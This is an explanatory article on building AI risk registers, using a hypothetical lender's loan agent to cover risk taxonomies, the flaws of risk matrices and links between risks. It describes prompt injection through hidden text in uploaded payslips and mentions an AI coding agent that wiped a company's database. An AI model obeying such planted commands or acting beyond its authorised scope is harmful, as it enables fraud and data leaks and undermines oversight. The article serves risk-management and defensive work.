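# AI risk registers that link hazards to legal duties and safety commitments

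## What a risk register is and why organisations link it to rules

A risk register is an organisation's record of the risks it has identified. For each risk, it lists an assessment, the person responsible for it, the measures against it and their current status. Builders, power companies and computer security teams have long kept risk registers, and the practice has spread to artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, includes risk registers among the techniques for governing AI risk and notes that organisations sometimes use them to satisfy a regulator.

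A plain risk register lists only hazards. The legal duties that apply to those hazards are in statutes and the legal department's files, and AI developers publish commitments about how they will handle their models. Linking a register to rules means recording which duties and commitments apply to which hazards, so that someone who looks up one can find the others.

### The basic terms

The usual definitions come from the guideline ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), and the vocabulary ISO 31073, both published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. India has adopted ISO 31073 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). ISO is revising ISO 31000, and its *Risk management* page for the third edition lists a committee draft that will replace the 2018 text.

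Both standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any departure from what was expected, so a risk may turn out well. People usually describe a risk by its source, the event that might happen, the consequences and the likelihood.

Suppose a European lender handles loan applications with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by reading files and operating other software with little supervision. The agent runs on another company's model, and the lender tuned it on past loan files in which some groups of applicants hardly appear. That gap is a risk source, an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination with others. The event is a change in circumstances, in this case that the agent begins to give low scores to people in those groups who could well repay. The consequence is the outcome for somebody's objectives. Applicants go without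 loans, and the lender loses business and may face claims. An event can also be something that fails to happen, such as a reviewer not catching a bad refusal, and one event can be the source of the next risk.

A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a policy, a device or a work habit. For example, the lender might compare approval rates between groups every month. ISO notes that a control may not have the effect that people intended or assumed. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, and according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text it can include risk that nobody has identified. A low figure in a register's "residual" column therefore covers only the risks that somebody identified.

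The definition of inherent risk is less settled. ISO 31073 has no entry for it, or for "risk register". Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, describe it as the risk that would exist if the organisation had done nothing at all. They mostly prefer "current risk", since a typical enterprise has already taken at least small steps. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest more simply that AI developers record an inherent level before mitigation and a residual level after it. The lender has never run its agent without passwords or access limits, so its inherent figure is hypothetical, and two firms with identical agents could record different figures. The figure means little unless the register also states which measures the assessor assumed were absent.

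The word "objectives" also leaves unclear whose objectives count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the broader ISO 31000 definition with the one in safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the lender could record unfair refusals as a risk of fines and bad press without mentioning the refused applicant. Here, the lender sensibly records the harm to the people affected first and its own losses second.

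### Where registers come from, and what they contain

Risk registers were used in project management and industrial safety before they were applied to AI. *Safety Risk Registers* (Balfe, Leva and colleagues, 2014) found them in medicine, construction, oil and gas, and electricity generation. It cites an earlier survey in which 67% of companies used some kind of register, most in a format they had designed themselves. Its case study is ESB, an Irish electricity company that wanted a single register for its power stations. The workshops at ESB began with a quiz, because staff could not be relied on to distinguish a hazard (smoking) from a risk (the probability of lung cancer) or a consequence (the cancer).

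The ESB case also shows how much an entry depends on who writes it. A transformer failure is serious for the station that can no longer export electricity. The effect on the company may be small if another station makes up the loss, and that station may even earn more. If investment follows the risk rating, each station also has a reason to exaggerate its risks. Balfe and colleagues proposed that specialists with a view across the whole company should review the entries.

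Enterprise risk management, the third discipline that uses risk registers, deals with this problem of combining many local views. Security staff keep a register for each important system, and the organisation merges those registers, rates the entries on a common scale and ranks them. Senior leaders then receive a short profile of the gravest risks. NIST IR 8286, a report by Quinn and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this process for federal agencies and private firms. Its template for a cybersecurity register, which has twelve fields, is a convenient public model.

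| Field | What the organisation enters |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for referring to the entry |
| Priority | The entry's importance relative to the others, as a rank or a grade |
| Risk description | A brief scenario, in phrasing common to all entries |
| Risk category | A theme for grouping and comparing entries |
| Likelihood | The estimated probability before any further response |
| Impact | The consequences to expect without any further response |
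| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact in combination |
| Response type | The general way of handling the risk |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of that response |
| Response description | What the organisation will actually do |
| Risk owner | The party accountable for the risk |
| Status | The risk's present condition and any follow-up |

Quinn and colleagues expect organisations to add or drop fields. They put longer reasoning in a separate "risk detail record", along with the assumptions, the people involved, the dates and the agreements with suppliers. The lender's contract with the model company belongs there.

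None of the twelve fields records a legal duty. Quinn and colleagues count regulators and legislators as part of the "external context", which informs the register but does not appear in it, and they treat compliance as one of four kinds of objective that a risk may threaten. ISO's vocabulary also includes the law only indirectly, as a possible source of an organisation's criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. A statute can therefore determine how a firm treats a risk without being recorded in the register. Someone who reads the register later cannot tell which controls were legally required and which the firm was free to drop.

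### The lender's five entries

The lender's register for the loan agent is short. The table shows only the columns that matter for now.

| Entry | Risk | Owner | Main control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Discriminatory loan decisions | Head of retail credit | Monthly comparison of approval rates; human review of refusals | Running |
| R2 | Hostile instructions hidden in documents the agent reads | Head of information security | Screening of uploaded documents | In testing |
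| R3 | Disclosure of personal data | Head of customer data | Agent can open only the current applicant's file | Running |
| R4 | Agent acts beyond its authorised scope | Head of lending operations | List of permitted actions; staff approve every payout | Partly in place |
| R5 | Harm that arises only from the interaction of many firms' agents | Chief risk officer, for want of anyone closer | None yet | Open |

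ISO 31073 defines a risk owner as someone with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. The table doesn't fully meet that definition. The head of retail credit can change the lending policy but has no say over the model underneath the agent. R5 is even harder to assign to an owner, because several lenders' agents, each working as its owner intended, might react to one another and together cut off credit to a whole region, and no single lender could foresee this from its own files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on risks from AI systems' interactions with financial and other institutions as particularly sparse, so it is more honest to leave the control column empty.

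The lender is a deployer, a firm that uses an AI system, so its entries concern one system, one task and identifiable applicants. A model developer cannot foresee every use, so its entries tend to start from what the model can do. Campos and colleagues propose that developers track measurable indicators of risk alongside measures of how well the safeguards work. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks must maintain a stated level of security to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1%. Public bodies also keep inventories, usually of dangers to a sector or a country, where other people control most of the safeguards. The governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes official risk inventories and updates to them among its indicators of risk monitoring.

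### Dangers, duties and promises

A reader of the lender's register may want to know what could go wrong, what the lender must do about it, or what another party has promised to do. These questions need different kinds of evidence, and a register that doesn't separate them will mislead readers.

A risk register records what could go wrong as risk scenarios. A risk scenario is a prediction that traces the chain from source through event to consequence for a named system and the people it affects, and experience can prove it wrong. A legal obligation sets out who must act, under what condition, and what they must do. It binds the lender whether or not the danger behind it ever appears. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is one source of such obligations. A safety commitment is an undertaking that an AI developer publishes and that the law requires only in part or not at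 all. The largest developers have collected theirs in documents they call safety frameworks.

R2 shows why the distinction matters. The danger is that an applicant uploads a payslip with white text on a white background instructing the agent to approve the loan. Suppose a rule requires the lender to secure its systems against tampering, and the model company has announced that it tests every new model against hidden instructions. If the lender's staff enter all this in one column and mark R2 "mitigated", they are taking credit for another company's test, whose results they may never have seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found companies had kept them unevenly. The promise is still worth recording, but it should be labelled as a promise and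 listed with any evidence that supports it.

Because the three are kept separate and explicitly linked, staff can use the register to answer questions that no single list could settle. If the lender wants to save money by dropping human review of refusals, the head of retail credit can look up which duties depend on that review. If a legislature amends a law, the lawyers can find the controls they need to re-examine. The register also shows which entries have no links, and the lender has to judge those dangers without outside guidance.

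### Compliance and risk reduction

Ziosi and colleagues list several uses of risk management, including regulatory compliance, assurance and informing an organisation's own decisions. A firm under pressure from a regulator can easily focus on compliance and neglect the other uses. R1 is an example of what the firm can then miss.

Suppose the lender's lawyers reduce its duties on unfair lending to a checklist of five acts: document the training data, test the agent for unequal treatment before release, tell applicants that an AI system is involved, let a person review refusals, and keep logs. The lender does all five, but it tests the agent on past applications, nearly all from cities. In spring it opens the service to rural customers, many of them seasonal workers, and refusals increase until the reviewer has only a minute or two for each and upholds almost every one. The chance of unfair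 refusals has risen sharply, but the lender still meets every item on the checklist, so it gets no warning. A ban on discrimination may apply to some of these refusals afterwards, provided they affect a group that the law protects.

A team can also reduce a risk without changing anything on its checklist of duties. The credit team discovers that the agent reads three months of payslips and so misjudges people who earn most of their money in summer. No duty on the list mentions seasonal workers, but the team has the agent read twelve months instead, and wrongful refusals fall.

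The two records differ because compliance, on a list like this one, is a yes-or-no fact about what the firm did, while risk is an estimate of what may happen to people. ISO notes that controls may not work as intended, so a firm can comply without reducing the risk. Having a reviewer satisfies the fourth item on the list, but whether the reviewer lowers R1 depends on how many wrong refusals they overturn, which the lender has to measure separately.

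A register can still decay in the same way. Balfe and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that registers become "tick-box" exercises when the people who fill them in have no real power over the risks. The head of retail credit is largely in that position, at least for faults in the supplier's model. A legislature can counter this by requiring assessors to explain their decisions. ONRSR (2025), Australia's national rail safety regulator, points to legal requirements that an assessor analyse each identified risk and keep a detailed record, including the reasons for accepting some control measures and rejecting others. A firm cannot meet such a duty just by owning the control. Even so, the regulator reports both good and poor practice in how the industry keeps its registers, and it has published a list of poor practices to avoid.

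## Writing and scoring one entry

The lender's five entries are still short labels. "Hostile instructions hidden in documents the agent reads" names a danger, but the head of information security cannot test it or estimate its likelihood until someone writes down which documents are involved, what the agent would do and who would be harmed. A team can start from a published list of AI hazards, which helps it find risks it had not thought of, but the team still has to do most of the writing.

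### Three ways to sort AI hazards

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers the risks named in other frameworks into one database. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it, and its 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The team kept the wording of the original documents, so one danger can appear many times under different names. A name such as "privacy" can also cover different dangers, such as a model leaking its training data or government surveillance of citizens.

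The team found that some frameworks described causes and others described harms, and that no single scheme could cover both, so it made two. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question has an "other" answer for mixed or unclear cases. R2 is easy to code as human, intentional and post-deployment. R1 is harder because the agent gives its unfair scores after deployment but the gap in the loan files existed before deployment, so a coder might well choose "other" for the timing.

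The domain scheme sorts risks by hazard or harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The privacy and security domain, for instance, has one subdomain for leaks of sensitive information and another for security vulnerabilities and attacks.

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into four categories by where they arise: the input (mainly training data), inference (when a trained model processes a request), the output, and non-technical matters such as governance. It also labels each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to it, and describes software that links the Atlas to other schemes. IBM has since added a heading for agents. Its *Attack on AI agents' external resources risk for AI*, last updated in May 2025, covers attackers who exploit the tools, databases or other agents an agent relies on. That description would suit a fraudster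 who tampers with the lender's document store better than one who uploads a doctored payslip.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for organisations that run agents. The framework starts with the elements of the system: its components (such as the model and its memory), its design (such as access controls) and its capabilities (such as running code or making payments). It then covers how an element could fail and what harm would follow.

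| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Place of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal scheme | Who or what causes the risk, with what intent, and when | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| MIT domain scheme | The hazard or harm | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Where the risk arises | Inference, as a prompt injection attack |
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | System element, failure mode and hazard | File and data management; external manipulation; several hazards |

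Other schemes have other starting points. AIR 2024, for example, takes its categories from regulations and company policies.

### Why one incident fits several categories

Suppose a payslip contains hidden instructions for the agent to approve the loan and quote the previous applicant's salary. In the MIT domain scheme, this upload belongs under security attacks, fraud and privacy, because the categories describe different parts of the chain from source to consequence. A security vulnerability is a source, an attack is an event, and a loss of privacy is a consequence. The subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers both a source and an event.

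The IBM categories divide the lender's entries in a similar way. Bagehorn and colleagues list biased data under training data, and tests that do not match real use under non-technical risks. R1 involves both, since the lender tuned its agent on unrepresentative files and tested it mostly on applications from cities. R3 also matches two risks. One is personal information in the training data, and the other is "exposing personal information", which IBM's online list, the *AI risk atlas*, places among the output risks.

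Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap but assign each risk to the single most relevant one. A single reviewer made most of these decisions, with discussion where needed, and the team has not yet tested whether outside users would classify new risks the same way. Two people at the lender could reasonably file R2 under different categories. If the chief risk officer counts entries by category, the totals will depend on who filed them. The lender can mostly avoid this problem by giving each entry one main category for counting and as many extra tags as it needs for searching.

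*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the audit firm Eticas, deals with the overlap by separating a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears. Leakage of personal information, for example, is one risk with three mechanisms: a model may repeat what a user typed in, reproduce personal data from its training, or mix up the data of different customers. An auditor can test each mechanism separately and see which ones lack a test. Eticas has not yet built a test for mixing up customers' data, the mechanism that worries the lender most in R3.

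A category's absence from one list is weak evidence that a firm can ignore it. The frameworks in the MIT database cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and only 7% of them include risks from interactions between agents, the subject of R5. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. That checklist would cover the risk in R5, but it might miss risks specific to lending, because the team left out frameworks for a single sector. The database also has no figures for likelihood or severity.

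### Writing R2 as a scenario

Khoo and colleagues require the risk in every entry to originate in an element of the system, involve a failure mode, and result in at least one hazard. They recognise three failure modes: the agent itself performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. They use "hazard" to mean the impact, such as a data breach or a biased decision, whereas in industrial safety and the ESB workshops the word usually means a source of danger. A lender that borrows the framework should therefore record the impact as the hazard.

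In the framework's standard phrasing, R2 is a security and safety risk caused by external manipulation of the agent's capability to manage files and data. This classifies the risk, but the full entry also needs details of this particular agent to describe it.

| Part of the entry | Text for R2 |
|---|---|
| System | The loan agent, which reads the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload |
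| Element (risk source) | File and data management: the agent takes in a document's text along with its own instructions and may confuse the two |
| Failure mode (event) | External manipulation: a fraudster hides a command in white text on a payslip, and the agent obeys it, marks the income as verified and recommends approval |
| Hazard (consequence) | Fraud: people whose identities the fraudster used face demands for debts they never took on, and the lender loses the money |
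| Conditions | Screening misses the hidden text, and the employee who approves the payout sees the agent's summary but not the payslip |
| Outside this entry | Forged payslips that would also deceive a human reader; disclosure of another applicant's data, which belongs to R3 |
| Evidence | Published demonstrations of the attack; the lender's own tests of its screening |

The longer version is more useful because people can check it. The security team can upload payslips with hidden commands and count how often the agent follows them. The row for conditions also suggests a control that the short label did not: the lender could show the original payslip to the employee who approves the payout. Because the entry excludes ordinary forgeries, nobody will count the same fraud under two headings.

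Khoo and colleagues supply a draft register that a team can adapt. Two of its entries are close to R2. One covers commands planted on websites that an agent visits, and the other covers commands in documents and web pages that an agent sees while operating a computer screen. The lender's agent reads uploaded files, so the lender has to change the route of attack described in the entry and check whether the recommended controls still make sense. For example, using structured search services instead of copying text from web pages does not stop commands in an uploaded payslip.

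### Whether an entry needs a precedent

The three-part rule can generate more entries than anyone could manage. Khoo and colleagues list 20 elements, three failure modes and nine kinds of hazard, which makes 540 combinations. They point out that some combinations make no sense, such as an agent's written instructions failing through a tool malfunction. They suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry case studies support.

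Four of the lender's entries would pass. Unfair decisions and leaks of personal data have long been documented. For R2, Khoo and colleagues cite several real cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands in material that a model reads. For R4, they cite an AI coding tool from Replit that wiped a software firm's database. R5, which concerns agents that belong to competing firms, would probably fail. Khoo and colleagues' draft register includes errors that spread between agents and feedback loops that escalate, but only within one organisation's system.

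The rule keeps out idle speculation well, but it works badly for R5 because a case study can exist only after someone has noticed a harm, traced it to an AI system and published the result. If several lenders' agents together cut off credit to a region, each lender would see only a modest rise in refusals, and perhaps nobody would write the case study. The rule also delays recording any new danger, and it would have kept out prompt injection until somebody demonstrated the first attack.

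The lender could apply the rule to the entries it scores and keep a short watch list for the rest. To be listed, a danger would need a written chain of events from source to consequence, a review date and an observation that would move it to the main register. For R5, that observation might be a sudden fall in approvals in one region at several lenders at once.

### Likelihood, severity and the risk matrix

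Organisations commonly rate each entry for likelihood and severity to decide which ones to address first. They then multiply the two ratings, or look up the pair in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Khoo and colleagues recommend a five-point scale for each rating. In their example of an invented research agent, they give prompt injection through malicious websites a 4 for impact, because the damage could spread beyond the system. They give it a 5 for likelihood, because attackers have succeeded before and need no access to the system.

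In this method, the organisation next sets a minimum score for each scale and requires explicit controls only for risks that reach both. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of the research agent's 38 applicable risks remain, and these require 17 controls. A more cautious firm with a coding agent sets both minimums at 3 and keeps 25 of 48 risks. This makes a long list manageable, but the result depends heavily on the minimums chosen.

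A more serious defect is that the scores themselves can rate the smaller of two risks higher, as Cox (2008) found by examining the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* For example, suppose the lender uses likelihood bands 20 percentage points wide, so that band 1 runs from 0 to 20% and band 2 from 20% to 40%. Its severity bands are €2m wide. The staff estimate R2 and R3 for the coming year as follows.

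| | R3: disclosure of personal data | R2: hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 19% | 21% |
| Loss if it happens | €3.9m | €2.1m |
| Likelihood band × severity band | 1 × 2 | 2 × 2 |
| Matrix score | 2 | 4 |
| Expected loss (likelihood × loss) | €0.74m | €0.44m |

The matrix ranks R2 and R3 the wrong way round. R2 gets twice the score of R3, although R3's expected loss is about two-thirds higher. This is because R2's extra two percentage points of likelihood happen to cross the edge of a band, which doubles its score, while R3's extra €1.8m of loss stays inside one band and adds nothing to its score.

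An entry that scores 1 × 2 can have an expected loss of anything from almost zero to €0.8m (20% of €4m), and one that scores 2 × 2 can have an expected loss of €0.4m to €1.6m. When both fall in the overlap, between €0.4m and €0.8m, the matrix can rank the smaller expected loss higher. Risks within the 2 × 2 cell can also differ fourfold in expected loss, a defect that Cox calls range compression. He calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

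Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the likelier risks are the milder ones. If half the lender's entries resembled R3, with a likelihood just under 20% and a severity just under €4m, and the other half resembled R2, the matrix would get every comparison between the two halves wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

People also introduce errors when they choose the ratings. Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which readers interpreted verbal descriptions of likelihood very differently, even with guidelines on what the words meant. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Multiplying two such ratings can only give 9, 12 or 16, so many entries get the same score.

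### Alternatives to a single score

The risk practitioner Julian Talbot replies that Cox recommended caution and did not tell anyone to abandon matrices. He also objects that the only consequence table in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define consequences. Clearer definitions would help with one of Cox's complaints, that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. They would not have helped with R2 and R3, which were ranked wrongly even though the bands were exact numbers.

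An alternative is to record ranges instead of bands. The lender's staff might put R3 at 12% to 26% with a loss of €2.5m to €5.5m, and R2 at 14% to 28% with a loss of €1.2m to €3m. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives an expected loss of €0.30m to €1.43m for R3 and €0.17m to €0.84m for R2. R3 looks worse, but the ranges overlap so much that the order remains uncertain. The ranges reflect what the lender knows more accurately than a score of 2 or 4 does.

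Breaking the scenario into steps is more work but gives the lender something to act on. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which retells an example from Cox about fuel leaks in which a matrix reverses two risks, proposes a quantitative tool based on attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram of the steps an attacker must complete. For R2, the lender might reason like this:

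- There is a 60% chance that a fraud ring tries the trick within a year, a 70% chance that its wording then gets past the screening, and a 50% chance that the agent obeys. Together these make 21%.
- A ring that succeeds submits 150 applications before anyone notices. Staff let 70% of them through, which is 105 loans. At €20,000 each, the loss is €2.1m.

The figures are guesses about things the lender can investigate, and they let staff see what a new control would change. Better screening might cut the share of hostile wording that gets through from 70% to 35%. The likelihood would fall to 10.5% and the expected loss to €0.22m. An alarm for clusters of similar applications might instead stop the ring after 50 applications, which would reduce the loss to €0.7m and the expected loss to €0.15m. If the two cost the same, the alarm is the better buy. On the matrix, both improvements bring R2 down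 to a score of 2, so the lender would have no reason to prefer either. Cox concluded more generally that an organisation cannot use a matrix's categories to allocate its money effectively.

Tests can replace some of the guesses. Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate this with published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The benchmark measured how often the model revealed email addresses that someone had placed in its input. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when asked directly, 51% after seeing one example of such a leak, and 84% after seeing three. Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on its own scale and grades the model on the worst of them. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden how sharply leaks increased after a single example.

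The firm describes its thresholds as a first attempt at calibration. Its "severity" measures how readily a model fails under a given attack, not how likely an attack is or how much a leak would harm the person whose data is exposed. Such a failure rate could fill in one step of the lender's chain for R3, but copying the 5 into the register's severity column would be a mistake.

Extreme harm needs separate treatment, because neither matrix scores nor expected losses handle it well. A 1% chance of losing €44m has the same expected loss as R2, yet it might put the lender out of business. The top one of the lender's five severity bands starts at €8m, so losses of €9m and €90m get the same rating. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, describes the same problem in a severity scale published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, where an accident with one or two deaths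 shares the top category with mass casualties. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ranking by category can conceal the differences that matter when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

The minimums that Khoo and colleagues use create another gap. Under the minimums for the research agent, a catastrophe rated 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood would need no explicit control. The lender can close this gap by sending the board any scenario that could shut down the firm or do lasting harm to many people, whatever its scores. This rule should apply only to scenarios with a written chain of events, since otherwise anyone could bring an entry to the board by imagining a bad enough outcome.

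### Evidence on whether registers help

Researchers have studied the flaws of risk matrices in more depth than how the matrices affect decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve risk management, and Khoo and colleagues say that their own framework has not yet been evaluated empirically.

The best evidence here comes from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the United Kingdom. Participants compared invented flood risks presented either in a matrix or in a short text. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.2 for people who read the text, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In the second, people who saw the standard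 matrix scored higher than those who read the text, but on a total that combined comparison questions with simple reading questions.

The labels on the axes mattered much more. The researchers told all participants that each step on the likelihood and impact scales stood for a fivefold increase. They took the likelihood steps from the British government's National Risk Register, which ranks impact levels but doesn't give the ratios between them. People who saw the steps labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 comparison questions right on average, while those who saw 1 to 5 got 7.6. The advantage remained after the researchers removed the questions whose answers could be read directly off the new labels. A lender whose bands grow by multiples could relabel its register in the same way at almost no cost, although the matrix would still have band edges and could still rank two risks in the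 wrong order.

These experiments tested whether members of the public understand a matrix. They did not follow risk owners who keep a register for years, argue over its entries and spend money on the results. In the only question about choices, participants decided whether a city should pay to reduce the likelihood of a flood or its impact. They slightly favoured reducing the impact, and none of the designs changed that, including the labels that had greatly improved comprehension.

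## Linking risks to one another

The lender records the disclosure of other applicants' data under R3, not R2, so a single doctored payslip can fall under two entries with different owners. Unless the register links them, the head of customer data may estimate R3 without accounting for such an attack.

### Why a flat list misleads

A flat list of risks rates the likelihood and severity of each one but does not record how they affect one another. A mild risk can therefore look unimportant even if it often leads to a severe one. A risk that seldom starts by itself can also look rare, even if other risks regularly cause it.

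*Modelling Risk Interactions to Re-evaluate Risks in Project Management* (Fang, Marle and Vidal, 2010) shows how much ignoring the links between risks can distort a ranking. In its illustrative example of seven risks, the one with the heaviest impact had only a 1% chance of arising by itself, so it ranked fifth when impact was multiplied by probability. However, three other risks could trigger it, and the most likely of those had a 35% chance of occurring. When the calculation included the links, the risk's probability rose to 31% and it moved to first place.

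Most methods for linking risks to one another come from large engineering projects. Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established hazard-analysis techniques on the most capable general-purpose AI systems as comparatively limited, so AI deployers have to borrow methods from engineering. Casotti and Zio, in *Network analysis-enhanced project risk management for nuclear power plant construction*, give the example of the Olkiluoto 3 reactor, where a welding error led to substantial design changes that then disrupted the schedule. They argue that traditional risk registers often miss such cascades. They add that the seventh edition of the *PMBOK Guide*, the Project Management Institute's handbook, encourages managers to think about whole systems but prescribes no formal tool for modelling how risks interact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-based risk interaction network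 model for risk management*, go further, arguing that interactions between risks invalidate an analysis that assumes the risks are independent.

### What to record about a link

An interdependency link is a recorded relation by which one risk changes the likelihood or severity of another. This is broader than the definition in *Network theory-based analysis of risk interactions in large engineering projects*, which covers only cases where one risk triggers another. The lender needs the broader version because its entries affect one another in four ways:

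- **One risk causes another.** A hidden command (R2) makes the agent quote a previous applicant's salary (R3).
- **One risk worsens another.** Staff were expected to stop 45 of a fraud ring's 150 applications. If the agent exceeds its authority (R4) and pays out without them, the loss from R2 rises from €2.1m to €3m, although the attack is no likelier.
- **Two risks share a cause.** A faulty update to the supplier's model could produce unfair scores (R1) and also make the agent more obedient to hidden commands (R2).
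- **A control for one risk raises another.** Showing the original payslip to the employee who approves a payout helps against R2, but it puts personal data in front of more people and so raises R3.

Each link also needs a direction, because reducing a cause reduces its effect, but reducing the effect seldom reduces the cause. Better document screening should mean fewer leaks, but a quicker response to leaks will not discourage fraudsters. The strength of a causal link is the probability that the cause, if it occurs, triggers the effect. That probability may be based on a test, a past incident or a guess, and the register should state which. The time lag between cause and effect matters because it determines whether anyone could intervene.

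| Link | Type | Strength | Evidence | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 → R4 | Causes | 0.25 | Staff estimate | Seconds |
| R2 → R3 | Causes | 0.30 | Staff estimate, published attacks | Seconds |
| R4 → R3 | Causes | 0.40 | Staff estimate | Up to several weeks |
| R4 → R2 | Worsens | Loss rises by €0.9m | Calculated from the R2 entry | Hours |
| Supplier's model → R1, R2, R4 | Shared cause | Not yet estimated | Supplier contract | From each model update |
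| Payslips shown to staff → R3 | Control for R2 raises R3 | Not yet estimated | Staff access lists | From the first day |

The link from R4 to R3 has a long lag because the agent might copy customer files into a shared folder where nobody opens them for weeks. A daily search of that folder could break the link. A similar search would not break the link between R2 and R3, because the agent obeys the command and discloses the salary in the same reply.

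Fang and Marle (2010), in *Interactions-based risk network simulation for project risk prioritization*, suggest catching missing links by comparing the causes that people name for each risk with the consequences that people name for the others. If the head of customer data lists R2 as a cause of R3, but the head of information security doesn't list R3 as a consequence of R2, the two have to discuss the mismatch and resolve it. Fang and Marle also distinguish five kinds of link, including sequential and exchange links, but their model treats all of them as potential causes. A lender that did the same could not tell a risk that triggers another from two risks that merely occur together.

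### Matrix, graph and Bayesian network

A dependency matrix is a square table with every risk on both axes. In the convention that Fang and Marle use, a column is a cause and a row is an effect. Their first version contains only ones and blanks, to record whether a link exists, and a later version contains strengths. The lender's matrix of causal links looks like this:

| Effect | Cause: R1 | Cause: R2 | Cause: R3 | Cause: R4 | Cause: R5 |
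|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | | | | | |
| **R2** | | | | | |
| **R3** | | 0.30 | | 0.40 | |
| **R4** | | 0.25 | | | |
| **R5** | | | | | |

Fang and colleagues sort risks into roles by which cells are filled. R2 has entries in its column but none in its row, so it is a source of trouble. R3 has the opposite pattern, so trouble accumulates there. R4 has entries in both and passes trouble on. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the two-step routes. The only one here runs from R2 through R4 to R3, with a strength of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. If a power of the matrix has a nonzero entry on the diagonal, the risk at that position can lead back to itself.

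A directed graph shows the same information visually, with a point for each risk and an arrow for each link. The lender's graph has one arrow from R2 to R3 and a second route through R4. People can discuss a graph more easily than a matrix, and they can see where a control would interrupt several routes at once. When there are many risks, though, looking for the points with the most arrows is a poor way to decide spending. Casotti and Zio built such a network for the construction of a pressurised water reactor and found limitations in choosing which risks to tackle by their position in the network alone. An algorithm that searched for the best combination of risks to tackle did substantially better at reducing how far problems could spread.

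A Bayesian network adds probabilities to a directed graph. Each risk has a table giving its probability under every combination of its direct causes. R3 has two causes in the lender's graph, so its table needs four rows, for when both have happened, only R2, only R4, or neither. The network then combines the tables into an overall probability for each risk. It can also work backwards from effects to causes. After a leak, for example, the lender could calculate how likely it is that a hidden command caused it. The network's arrows must never form a loop.

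### A worked calculation

Suppose the lender's staff make new estimates for the coming year, which replace the figures in the earlier matrix example. A risk's stand-alone probability is the chance that it happens for reasons other than the linked entries. Staff estimate this at 20% for R2, 5% for R4 and 2% for R3. The link strengths are the three in the matrix.

They still need a rule for combining causes. Under the noisy-OR rule, every cause that has occurred gets one independent chance to trigger the effect, with a probability equal to the strength of its link. The stand-alone probability counts as one more chance. The effect fails to happen only if all the chances fail, so

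probability of effect = 1 − (1 − stand-alone probability) × (1 − strength of first active link) × (1 − strength of next active link) …

The only cause of R4 to consider is R2, which has a 20% probability. The probability of R4 is 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 = 28.75% if R2 happens and stays at 5% if it does not. The overall probability of R4 is therefore 0.20 × 28.75% + 0.80 × 5% = 9.75%.

R3 takes more work because R2 affects it both directly and through R4. The safe way is to split the year into cases by whether R2 happens, then split each case by whether R4 happens.

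| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of R3 in that case | Contribution to R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 and R4 | 0.20 × 0.2875 = 5.75% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 58.8% | 3.38% |
| R2 only | 0.20 × 0.7125 = 14.25% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 = 31.4% | 4.47% |
| R4 only | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.60 = 41.2% | 1.65% |
| Neither | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | 2% | 1.52% |

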